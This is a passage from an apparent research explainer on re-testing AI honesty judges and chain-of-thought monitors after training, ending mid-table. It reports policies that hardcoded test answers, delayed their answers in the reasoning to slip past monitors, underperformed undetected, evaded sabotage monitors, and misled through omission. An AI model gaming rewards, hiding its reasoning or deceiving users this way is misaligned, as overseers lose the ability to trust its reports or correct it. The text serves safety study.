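The researchers also used a linear probe on the policy's activations. All three monitors passed a test on 256 transcripts, half of which showed cheating, from a run without a monitor. The AUC was 0.775 for the probe, 0.751 for SCL and 0.732 for Cut. A prompted language model that read the reasoning and the code had an AUC of 0.505, no better than chance, so the researchers did not train against it.

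They then trained three policies against each monitor, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The table gives the results for SCL and Cut, with the run without a monitor for comparison:

| Monitor in the reward | Seed | Median score after training | Cheating | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 (SCL score) | 98% | 0% |
| SCL | 0 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
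| SCL | 1 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 88% | 3% |
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 9% | 34% |

With the same monitor and settings, cheating ranged from 16% to 94% across three SCL runs and from 9% to 93% across three Cut runs, but the median score was zero in every run. The average scores were no more helpful. For SCL, they stayed between 0.014 and 0.019. For Cut, the run with 93% cheating averaged 0.020, while the other two averaged 0.127 and 0.154, so a developer who kept the Cut policy with the lowest average score would have kept the one that cheated most.

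The policies that cheated had learned to begin their reasoning with generic planning text, which delayed the answer until after the point the monitor checked. In one SCL run, all 128 sampled transcripts began with nearly the same sentence about reading the tests carefully, and 119 of the 120 cheating solutions were hardcoded answers. The monitors still measured the same thing as before training, but an early answer was no longer a sign of cheating.

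Part of the problem lies in how the researchers turned the score into a penalty. They compared each transcript with the others in its GRPO group:

z = (ψ − group mean) / group standard deviation

R = R_env − max(z, 0)

Here R_env is the reward from the visible test, including the length penalty. Only transcripts where the policy settles on its code earlier than the group average lose reward. If it settles equally late in all eight transcripts in a group, none loses reward, whether or not the policy cheats. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this made a score near zero easy to reach, but it doesn't explain why policies with such different behaviour reached the same score.

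Only the hidden tests separated the policies. They also helped rule out that the three better runs had merely lost the ability to pass the visible test. In those runs, 70% to 79% of the solutions that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs that ended in near-total cheating. Many solutions in the better runs failed the visible test, but the researchers read 90 of these failures and found that 88 were genuine attempts with mistakes.

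Such a check is easy for coding problems because hidden tests can provide it without relying on the monitor or the reasoning. An honesty judge would need fresh, independent labels instead. A low judge score does not show that a policy is honest. The coding agent's invented flag counts illustrated this earlier, and the median scores are a measured instance of it.

### How far the result goes

Zhou and Tao used one model with 8 billion parameters, one type of problem and three seeds per monitor. This is enough to show that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but not how often this happens or which monitor is better. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), and earlier work had often found cheating and evasion of probes at that setting. Training lasted 120 steps, and the three better policies might have cheated more if it had continued.

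It is also unclear whether SCL and Cut prevented any cheating. The only run without a monitor ended in near-total cheating, and so did all three runs with the probe, which had almost no effect on the reward. Three of the six runs with SCL or Cut did not end that way. If the monitors made no difference and three of the ten runs avoided near-total cheating by chance, all three would be among those six about one time in six.

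### A probe read at the wrong token

The probe failed for a simpler reason. Zhou and Tao had tested it on activations at the end of the policy's code. During training, the software instead appended a short exchange in which the policy was asked whether it had responded truthfully and answered yes, then applied the probe to the last token of that exchange. The probe's score there stayed at about one in a billion from the first recorded step to the last.

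The penalty was therefore practically zero throughout, and cheating reached 95% to 97% in all three runs. A developer who watched only the score could have concluded that training had completely succeeded. The score was at its minimum from the start, so training can't have lowered it, and the policies didn't have to learn to evade anything. The experiment doesn't show how a properly connected probe would have performed.

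The AUC of 0.775 was a correct measurement of a probe that the training run never used. Running the labelled transcripts through the training software would probably have exposed the mismatch before training began, because known cheating would have scored near zero. The same check makes sense for any judge whose input differs between training and testing, for example because the software truncates long reasoning or adds a closing question.

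### Keeping reasoning away from graders

OpenAI's reinforcement learning guidelines, published on 29 September 2026, recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. The guidelines also recommend monitoring agents while they run and penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer who applied the same approach to honesty would penalise lies based only on outputs and actions, and reserve any judge that reads the reasoning for held-out evaluation.

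Anthropic has broken this rule by accident several times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the most recent case, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that graders had also seen the reasoning during part of its own training. It argued that this probably did little harm, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but describes a kind of damage that this evidence would not reveal.

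Suppose a policy mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of the transcripts that such a grader sees, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the grader handled 1.5% of transcripts, so about 15 transcripts in a million would be affected. Over a long training run, the policy might learn to leave those goals out of its reasoning, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The score is an average, like a judge's recall, so it can miss the loss of the rare cases that matter most. The reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress something of this kind at roughly 3%.

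The review also warns against focusing too much on such accidents. Training on outputs can affect the reasoning too, and OpenAI trains some models on text from earlier models, which may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Either effect could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and takes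 this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. But monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to Astra's system card, which the LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length. Davies and Bearman report that the card also describes the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded". If a policy can work out a lie without writing anything down, its written reasoning is only weakly linked to its output, and penalizing that reasoning does little to discourage the lie.

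None of this shows that OpenAI penalised Astra's reasoning. Press reports offer another possible cause, a "looped" architecture that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not fully confirmed that Astra uses it. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) did not necessarily blame the design for making Astra harder to monitor. They worried more that other companies would adopt it and take it further. Google DeepMind has also said that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although it says the model's reasoning is still legible and informative.

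By November 2026, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Outsiders struggle to check such results or compare them between companies because developers mostly rely on private evaluations and have no common standard method. Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each of their five conditions and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left at least one indicator unreported.

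OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Better behaviour would produce that result, but if the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favour Astra, so an improvement in behaviour is more plausible, but the number of flags can't show how large it is.

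## How can anyone tell which of the trained policy's statements are lies?

To label a statement as a lie, a developer has to establish that it is false and that the policy believed it was false. If the coding agent says "all tests pass", the developer can rerun the tests to check whether that is false, but what the agent believed depends on what it had seen and how it interpreted it. The honesty judge under test cannot supply these labels, because a judge scored against its own verdicts is always right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, similarly point out that if a language model that reads the whole transcript labels a benchmark, that model is a perfect detector by definition.

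### Evidence of belief

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The context may contain clear evidence for it, such as the output of a command. The model may assert it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. Or the model may have done well on training data that it could only have predicted by learning the fact. The paper calls a falsehood contextual if the transcript itself provides the evidence, and introspective if a labeller also has to know something about the model. A false test report just after a log of failures is contextual. A false denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying.

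Training can make this evidence out of date. Suppose the coding agent consistently said before training that a certain encryption library was insecure, and now tells a user in a hurry that the library is safe. It may still believe the library is insecure and be lying. But it may also have come to believe the library is safe, or have learned to reassure hurried users without drawing on any belief about the library. Cooney and colleagues raise both alternatives for models fine-tuned to say false things. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

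A developer therefore has to repeat the neutral questions after training, but the new answers may not show whether the agent is lying. If the agent now calls the library safe in every setting, either its belief has changed or it has extended the lie to neutral questions. Labeling the statement from the new answers alone could mistake a lie for an honest error, and labeling it from the old answers alone could do the reverse. The developer can reduce this risk by questioning both versions of the policy. If both contradict the statement, the developer can be fairly confident in labeling it a lie. If only the old version does, the developer needs other evidence before doing so.

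That evidence can come from behaviour that the policy has no reason to disguise. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned some models to believe that the user was a woman and others to believe that the user was a man, and trained them all to deny knowing this. They then gave the models tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B 60% of the time. The belief was relevant to the tasks but not strictly required, so a model that didn't act on it may still have held it.

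Asking the policy whether it lied is less reliable. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and it falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, found 2,768 transcripts in which an agent admitted a falsehood although the scorer had flagged none. The researchers checked the statements the agents listed and found a verifiable falsehood in only 795 of these transcripts.

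### Planted facts, hidden tests and logs

Labels are easiest to defend when the developer controls the facts. FIBS, a dataset built by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, contains 163,016 transcripts labelled from their context alone. The researchers made most of them by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, so the truthful answer is known in advance. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a comparison with the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate leaves out any mistakes that Fable shares with the labels.

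Almost none of the tested models had written any of these transcripts. To re-validate a judge, a developer would have to plant facts in new prompts and let the trained policy write its own replies. This reveals only lies about the planted facts. The developer would also know only what the policy was told, which it may not have accepted as true.

Held-out program tests, such as the hidden tests in Zhou and Tao's experiment, can show that code is wrong regardless of what the policy wrote about it. They don't show whether the policy believed what it wrote, since an agent may sincerely report that a fix works when it goes on to fail a test the agent never saw.

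A log of the agent's actions shows what information it had. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools under pressure, labels deception from this record and makes no claim about intent. A failed task, a changed plan or a tool error does not by itself count as deception. An agent is also not labeled deceptive if it relied on a corrupted result that it had no reason to suspect.

Even if the log shows three failures just before the agent's report, the agent may have talked itself out of believing them. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task, examined 20 false claims that the agents had acknowledged were false. In 18 cases the agent then argued away its doubts, and in 12 of those it came to treat the false claim as true. It is unclear whether these 12 count as lies under a strict definition, so a developer should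 decide how to label such cases before counting them.

An agent's actions can be better evidence of what it believes than the text it has read. If the coding agent left the three failing tests out of its final run, it is hard to argue that it had overlooked them. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no way to tell which statement reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues see promise in studying agents because an agent's actions can contradict its words, but they warn that behaviour in realistic settings often has several plausible explanations.

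### Comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure

If neither the context nor the log contains the truth, a developer can compare what the policy says with and without a reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first puts a model under pressure to say something false, then asks about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records that the model has no belief and does not count the statement made under pressure as a lie.

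This method can miss lies about anything other than the chosen proposition. In one MASK scenario, a church's staff know that the building has rodents, and a visitor asks whether they know of any. The model admitted to a "minor pest issue" but invented two details, that it was confined to separate areas and that a pest control company was dealing with it. Smith and colleagues point out that MASK labelled this reply honest because the model had not lied about whether the staff knew.

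The method can also mistake random variation for lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic. They recorded each model's answer to a neutral question, repeated the question under pressure, and looked for contradictions. In the tests for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, towards or away from that opinion. The original labels counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, including the random ones.

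The researchers then had GPT-5 review the labels with full access to the ground-truth information, and about 25% of them changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself, 46% changed. Because the reviewer was a model, the 25% shows how unstable the labels were and is not a measured error rate. Hopkins and colleagues say that in random samples, GPT-5's labels often matched their own better than the original labels did. The published comparison covers one human annotator and at most ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 60% to 100% of examples, depending on the category.

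The answer key may be wrong too. Cooney and colleagues examined a test that labels a model as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly in neutral settings but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. The questions came from WMDP, a question set about hazardous knowledge. A model used to check the key flagged roughly a third of the questions as having wrong, ambiguous or missing answers, and spot checks by hand found a similarly high error rate. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies.

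### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. This is narrower than lying, because a model can knowingly say something false without trying to mislead anyone. They argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, since apparent cases often have another explanation.

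A false statement from the trained policy may be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without planning to, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be carrying out a trained response. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, a case that closely resembles training against a judge. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. To find out which, researchers would need more than the summaries. They would have to change the circumstances, including what the model believes about its situation, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

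The model may instead be playing a role. In another MASK scenario, it plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the facility was secure, but surrounded this with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. A novelist who writes dialogue for a dishonest character is not lying to readers. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they were implausible.

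A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so even under fairly persistent questioning. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it identified itself as Gemini again after one message saying that it could stop roleplaying. A labeller who compared Gemini's usual answer with its answer under the first prompt would record a lie, although Gemini may have been sincere.

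Intent matters less for re-validation, because a false test report misleads the user whether the agent planned it or acted out of habit. But the developer still has to establish what the agent believed, and Smith and colleagues stress that looking for known falsehoods instead of deception does not remove this difficulty. Roleplay should be less of a problem if the developer tests the agent on ordinary coding tasks instead of invented dramatic scenarios.

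Written reasoning can settle some cases, but if it is the only basis for labelling, every lie it doesn't reveal will be labelled honest. This is a particular risk if training has penalised incriminating reasoning. Cooney and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the reasoning clearly showed the model's contrary belief. This selection partly explains why the judge that read the reasoning outperformed the other detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A set of verified lies therefore leaves out any lie that nobody can detect.

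### Can another language model provide the labels?

A developer with thousands of transcripts will probably want a language model to label them. EleutherAI, a research group, encountered one risk of this while taking part in a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Its researchers chose 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, which said that the model didn't know the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest. Three judge models separated the two groups with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the reply's wording gave no clue.

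The judges seem to have used their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. Whether a judge knew the answer to a question predicted the label with an AUC of about 0.82. When one model did not know an answer, the other also did not know it about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% for questions in general.

A labelling model that works this way will do well on common knowledge but may fail on facts it hasn't learned, and the honesty judge probably has similar gaps. If both accept the same false statement, the developer records the transcript as honest and doesn't notice the error. Some of the earlier experiments showed that training against one judge can make such shared errors more common.

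Fine-tuning the labelling model on known kinds of lies may not help it detect new kinds. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of their lie types. On those types, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting without fine-tuning. They suspect that the detectors learned surface features of each setting, such as a pattern of agreement, and the noisy labels may have contributed. A policy trained against a judge may have moved towards kinds of lies absent from the labelled data, where a fine-tuned labeller may be weakest.

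Reference information makes labelling much easier. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) tells the labelling model what the agent secretly did wrong, then asks whether the agent made a materially false statement about it. The labeller can compare the agent's account with a known fact instead of guessing at the truth. For the coding agent, the developer could give the labeller the log and the results of a fresh test run. The honesty judge should get only the information it will have in normal use, or the test will overstate its performance.

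The labelling instructions also matter, as the comparison of GPT-4o's two prompts in the DolusChat experiments showed. People can find labelling problems by checking a sample of the labels without seeing the judge's verdicts. They also need the reference information, because they can't observe the policy's beliefs directly. Their time is expensive and probably best spent measuring how often the labelling model is wrong.

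### Misleading reports without a false sentence

The coding agent could also write "The fix is in place and all the login tests pass" without mentioning that three payment tests failed. The statement may still be true. EleutherAI warns that deception in long tasks may consist of omissions or slanted reporting, with no clearly false claim. Current benchmarks compare a specific claim with an established belief, so they are poorly suited to such reports. EleutherAI also doubts that a judge weaker than the agent could assess the many judgement calls in a long piece of work.

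Misleading reports of this kind can be more common than false ones. Of 135 agents in *Trilemma* that pursued one task at the expense of another, 41 made false claims and 66 others misdirected their listener without saying anything false. A labeller who looked only for false claims would have missed more than 60% of the deceptive agents.

Studies treat omission and misleading framing differently, so their deception rates are not directly comparable. *Inter-Agent Influence* does not flag omission, emphasis or persuasive framing. *AgentDecept* counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact was important, and leaving it out would mislead the user. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* scores misdirection separately from false statements. An agent misdirects if it presents an innocent explanation as the main cause of a problem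 it created, even if it also admits what it did.

Separate labels are better for re-validation, because training may turn one form of deception into another. Suppose training turns 150 of the coding agent's 200 lies per 1,000 transcripts into misleading omissions. Its lie rate falls from 20% to 5%, but it misleads users as often as before.

A definition based only on false statements can also count too much as lying. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The competition's definition counts this as a lie, although the reply deceives nobody. Labellers need a rule for openly declared falsehoods, as well as for fiction and sarcasm.

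### How label errors distort the results

Small labelling errors matter most when lies are rare. Suppose the judge passes 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain lies. The labeller finds all 20 but also wrongly marks 3% of the 980 honest transcripts, which adds about 29. The developer then counts 49 missed lies, more than twice the true number. If the judge caught 80 other lies, its recall is 80%, but the developer would calculate 62%. Even an error rate of 0.74%, the estimate for FIBS, would add about seven false positives to the 20 real lies.

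If the developer knows the labeller's error rates, they can correct for them. Let a be the share of transcripts that the labeller marks as lies, s the share of real lies that it finds, and f the share of honest transcripts that it wrongly marks. The true share of lies is then

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

With a = 4.94%, s = 100% and f = 3%, this gives the correct 2%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the developer believed f was 2%, the estimate would be 3%, and if they believed it was 4%, about 1%. They also have to measure s and f on the trained policy's transcripts, because a labeller may make different mistakes on new kinds of replies.

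A labeller that shares the judge's blind spots causes a more serious error. In the earlier evasion example, the judge let 960 transcripts pass, of which 240 contained lies. Suppose that the labeller finds only 10% of these and again wrongly marks 3% of honest transcripts:

| | Few missed lies | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts the judge lets pass | 1,000 | 960 |
| Lies among them | 20 (2%) | 240 (25%) |
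| Lies the labeller finds | 20 | 24 |
| Honest transcripts marked as lies | 29 | 22 |
| Apparent missed lies | 49 (4.9%) | 46 (4.8%) |

The two policies look almost the same, although one has more than ten times as many undetected lies. Checking each apparent lie against the log would take little work and remove most of the false positives, but it would also lower the evading policy's count from 46 to 24, making that policy look even better. To find the other 216 lies, the developer also has to check transcripts that the labeller marked as honest.

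## How is a judge re-tested on the trained policy's own transcripts?

To re-test a judge, a developer gives the old and new versions of the policy the same fresh prompts, runs the unchanged judge on both sets of transcripts, and uses independent labels to identify which transcripts contain lies. There is no standard procedure, so the steps below combine methods from several studies, most of which measured correctness or quality rather than lying.

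1. Before training, fix the judge, its instructions and its threshold. Set aside prompts that the policy will not see in training, and write down what result would count as a failure.
2. Train with several random seeds, and save checkpoints (copies of the policy) throughout each run.
3. Train a control policy on the same task reward without the judge's penalty. If true labels are available, train another with a penalty for actual lies.
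4. Have every policy, including the original, respond to the set-aside prompts.
5. Run the judge, then draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts.
6. Label the samples without showing the labellers the judge's verdict or which policy wrote the transcript.
7. Scale the samples up to the full set of transcripts, and calculate the judge's error rates with intervals.

### Before and during training

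If the developer changed the judge's threshold or instructions between the two tests, a change in the judge's error rates could come from either the judge or the policy. Wang therefore set each judge's threshold before training and kept it fixed to the end.

A judge can also change without anyone editing it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a judge that searched the web to check whether works cited by language models existed. Partway through the study, the searches became less reliable, and the judge more often failed to confirm real works. Re-running a judge on the old test set can detect this kind of change. If it catches fewer of the same lies than before, the judge or its software has changed. The old test set can't show whether the policy has learned to evade the judge.

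The set-aside prompts should resemble those the policy will receive in use but not repeat the training prompts, because the policy may have learned what the judge accepts on a particular prompt. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared each candidate test item with the training data using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and discarded any item that was too similar.

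Fresh prompts are not enough to re-test a judge if the training judge also does the scoring. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), reward rose on held-out prompts as well as on training prompts, so the policy probably had not just memorised its training prompts. But a policy that had learned a general way to fool the judge would produce the same rise in both rewards. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges.

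The choice of checkpoints to test matters because evasion can start late. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, five of the six monitored runs that ended in near-total cheating reached that stage between steps 28 and 58, but the sixth reached it only at step 96 of 120, so a test at step 80 would have missed it. Zhou and Tao had planned to save each policy every 20 steps, but they kept neither the intermediate copies nor the raw SCL and Cut scores from each step, so they could tell when runs turned to cheating but not how those scores changed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge's scores for policies trained against reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, probably because the policies had found an effective strategy. A developer also shouldn't use the training judge's score to choose which checkpoint to release, since the highest score may belong to the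 policy that exploits the judge most.

Training with several seeds shows whether a method gives consistent results, and Zhou and Tao's method did not. Labelling more transcripts from one run can't replace further runs. Even if all three runs of one method and none of the three runs of another ended in near-total cheating, a standard significance test would give p = 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The policy that the developer intends to release needs its own re-test, whatever the results from other seeds.

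The control policy shows what would have happened without the penalty, since training on coding tasks may itself change how often an agent lies and in what way. The judge also scores the control's transcripts, but those scores don't affect the control's reward. A control trained with true labels shows how much the training recipe could have achieved with a perfect judge.

Wang also used a control of this kind to explain a misleading improvement. After 50 steps of training against Qwen 3B, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it sampled each token from its probabilities, but by only 3.5 points (interval −2.4 to 9.4) when it always picked the most probable token. Training had mainly made the answers less varied. The same thing happened when the reward was based on true answers, so the effect came from the training recipe rather than the judge. A developer should therefore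 generate the old and new transcripts with the same sampling settings, preferably those that users will get.

### Sampling and labelling

After training, most of the remaining lies may be in transcripts the judge doesn't flag, so the developer has to label some of those as well as the flagged ones. Sampling the two groups separately lets the developer choose how many transcripts to label from each.

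Every group needs some labels, including any group the judge did not process. Naboulsi checked the labels by hand, group by group, and found that the judge's recall was 78.1% (interval 67.3% to 86.0%). But in one group of citations that the judge had never examined, the recorded label was right in only 12 of 20 cases.

Labellers who see a judge's verdict may be influenced by it, so Naboulsi did not fill in the verdicts before labelling by hand. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers used a judge's scores to choose a balanced sample, then hid from the labellers both the scores and the name of the model that had written each text.

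Labellers also need training. Chang and colleagues asked labellers whether a set of instructions contained a failure serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. In early trials, many labellers treated every departure from the reference instructions as a serious failure, or overlooked indisputable failures in fluent text. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With better training materials and a qualification test, it rose to 0.59. Having three people label 200 examples cost $3,600, so a developer has good reason to plan the samples in advance.

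### A worked example

Suppose the coding agent, like the policy in the earlier worked example, initially lies in 20% of its transcripts, and the judge catches about nine lies in ten. The developer collects 10,000 transcripts before training and 10,000 after, each time labeling all the flagged transcripts and 400 of the unflagged ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts | 1,900 | 200 |
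| Lies among them | 1,800 | 150 |
| Unflagged transcripts | 8,100 | 9,800 |
| Lies in a sample of 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 20 (5%) |
| Estimated lies among all unflagged transcripts | 203 | 490 |
| Estimated total lies | 2,003 (20.0%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Recall | 90% | 23% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Undetected lie rate | 2.0% | 4.9% |

Applying the sample's 5% lie rate to all 9,800 unflagged transcripts gives an estimate of 490 undetected lies. Total lying has dropped by about two thirds, but undetected lying has more than doubled. Recall has fallen from 90% to 23%, but the undetected lie rate is more worrying because recall can fall even when a policy becomes more honest.

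The scaling step is essential. Without it, the developer would count 150 caught lies and 20 missed ones in the labels from after training and calculate a recall of 88%, which would make the judge seem almost as good as before.

### How certain are the estimates?

Twenty lies in a sample of 400 could come from a true rate somewhat above or below 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range. With p for the share found, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

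(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 in 400, the interval is about 3.3% to 7.6%. Since 98% of the transcripts are unflagged, the undetected lie rate after training is between 3.2% and 7.4%, and recall is between 17% and 32%. For 10 in 400, the interval is 1.4% to 4.5%. The undetected lie rate before training was therefore between 1.1% and 3.7%, and recall was between 83% and 94%.

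The two intervals for the undetected lie rate overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean the increase could easily be chance. To get the lower end of the interval for the increase, the developer combines the distance from the new rate to its lower end with the distance from the old rate to its upper end:

2.9 − √((4.9 − 3.2)² + (3.7 − 2.0)²) ≈ 0.5

The upper end, calculated in the same way from the other two distances, is about 5.6. Undetected lying has therefore probably increased, by between 0.5 and 5.6 percentage points. The best estimate is that it more than doubled, but the data are compatible with a much smaller increase.

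Most of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged transcripts. Before training, the developer could have labelled only 200 of the 1,900 flagged transcripts. If 190 of the 200 were lies, the uncertainty from this smaller sample would move the estimate of recall by less than one percentage point. The 1,700 labels saved would be far more useful among the unflagged transcripts, where halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

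A sample of unflagged transcripts may contain no lies even when the undetected lie rate is above zero. If a share q of the unflagged transcripts are lies, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of q ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A sample of 300 without a lie therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, or 98 lies among the agent's 9,800 unflagged transcripts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 labels with no lies found. The rule assumes that the labeller recognises every lie. If the labeller finds only 80% of them, the bound for 300 labels rises to 1.25%.

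*Beyond Reasoning* reports a small re-test, which the judge passed. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions and had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The judge's agreement with people rose from 89% to 95%, and it accepted no answer that people rejected in either sample. By the rule of three, wrongly accepted answers could make up as much as 3% of the trained models' output. If half of the 100 post-training answers were wrong, the judge could be missing up to 6% of wrong answers, which is still far better than the miss rates Wang measured. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, so a merely plausible answer had little chance of passing.

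A developer who has an answer key for every prompt doesn't need to sample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's reward with the true correctness of all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during each training run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to push its average reward above its accuracy. With a simpler way of reading a score from the same judge model, the gap was 9 to 13 points. For the coding agent, prompts with planted facts could serve as a partial answer key, which would let a developer check the judge throughout training, but only on lies about those facts.

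### Reading the result

With T for the share of all transcripts that contain lies and U for the undetected lie rate,

recall = 1 − U/T

Two of the four possible combinations of changes in T and U therefore determine which way recall moves, while the other two do not.

| All lies (T) | Undetected lies (U) | Recall | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | Rises or falls | The policy has become more honest, even if the judge now catches a smaller share of its lies. |
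| Fall | Rise | Falls | The policy lies less often, but the lies that the judge misses have become more common. |
| Rise | Fall | Rises | The policy lies more often in ways that the judge catches, perhaps because the task reward outweighs the penalty. |
| Rise | Rise | Rises or falls | The policy lies more often and gets more lies past the judge. |

The worked example belongs in the second row. As in the earlier example, users benefit if nobody acts on the flags, but not if the developer blocks every flagged transcript. With blocking, the share of lies among the transcripts users receive has doubled from 2.5% to 5%.

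The table shows what changed, but the developer needs the control policy to find out why. Suppose the control, trained without the penalty, lies in 25% of its transcripts and has an undetected lie rate of 4.8%. Training on the task alone would then explain the rise in undetected lies, and the penalty would have removed most of the detected lies without adding undetected ones. If the control's undetected lie rate had instead stayed at 2.0%, the penalty would be the likely cause of the rise.

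A pass mark should apply to the upper end of the interval, because a rule based on the estimate alone would make it easier to pass with a small sample that happened to contain few lies. But the developer then has to label enough transcripts to make a pass possible. If the rule required the upper end of the interval for the undetected lie rate to be below 3%, even the original agent would fail with 400 labels, because its interval reaches 3.7%.

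### Would a new threshold help?

A judge with 23% recall may still score most lies above honest transcripts, in which case lowering the threshold would restore much of its recall. But if the missed lies no longer score higher than honest transcripts, lowering it would mostly add false alarms.

Suppose the developer sorts the 9,800 unflagged transcripts by score and considers also flagging the 500 most suspicious. The table shows two possibilities, both of which fit the results above:

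| | Ranking mostly intact | Ranking mostly lost |
|---|---|---|
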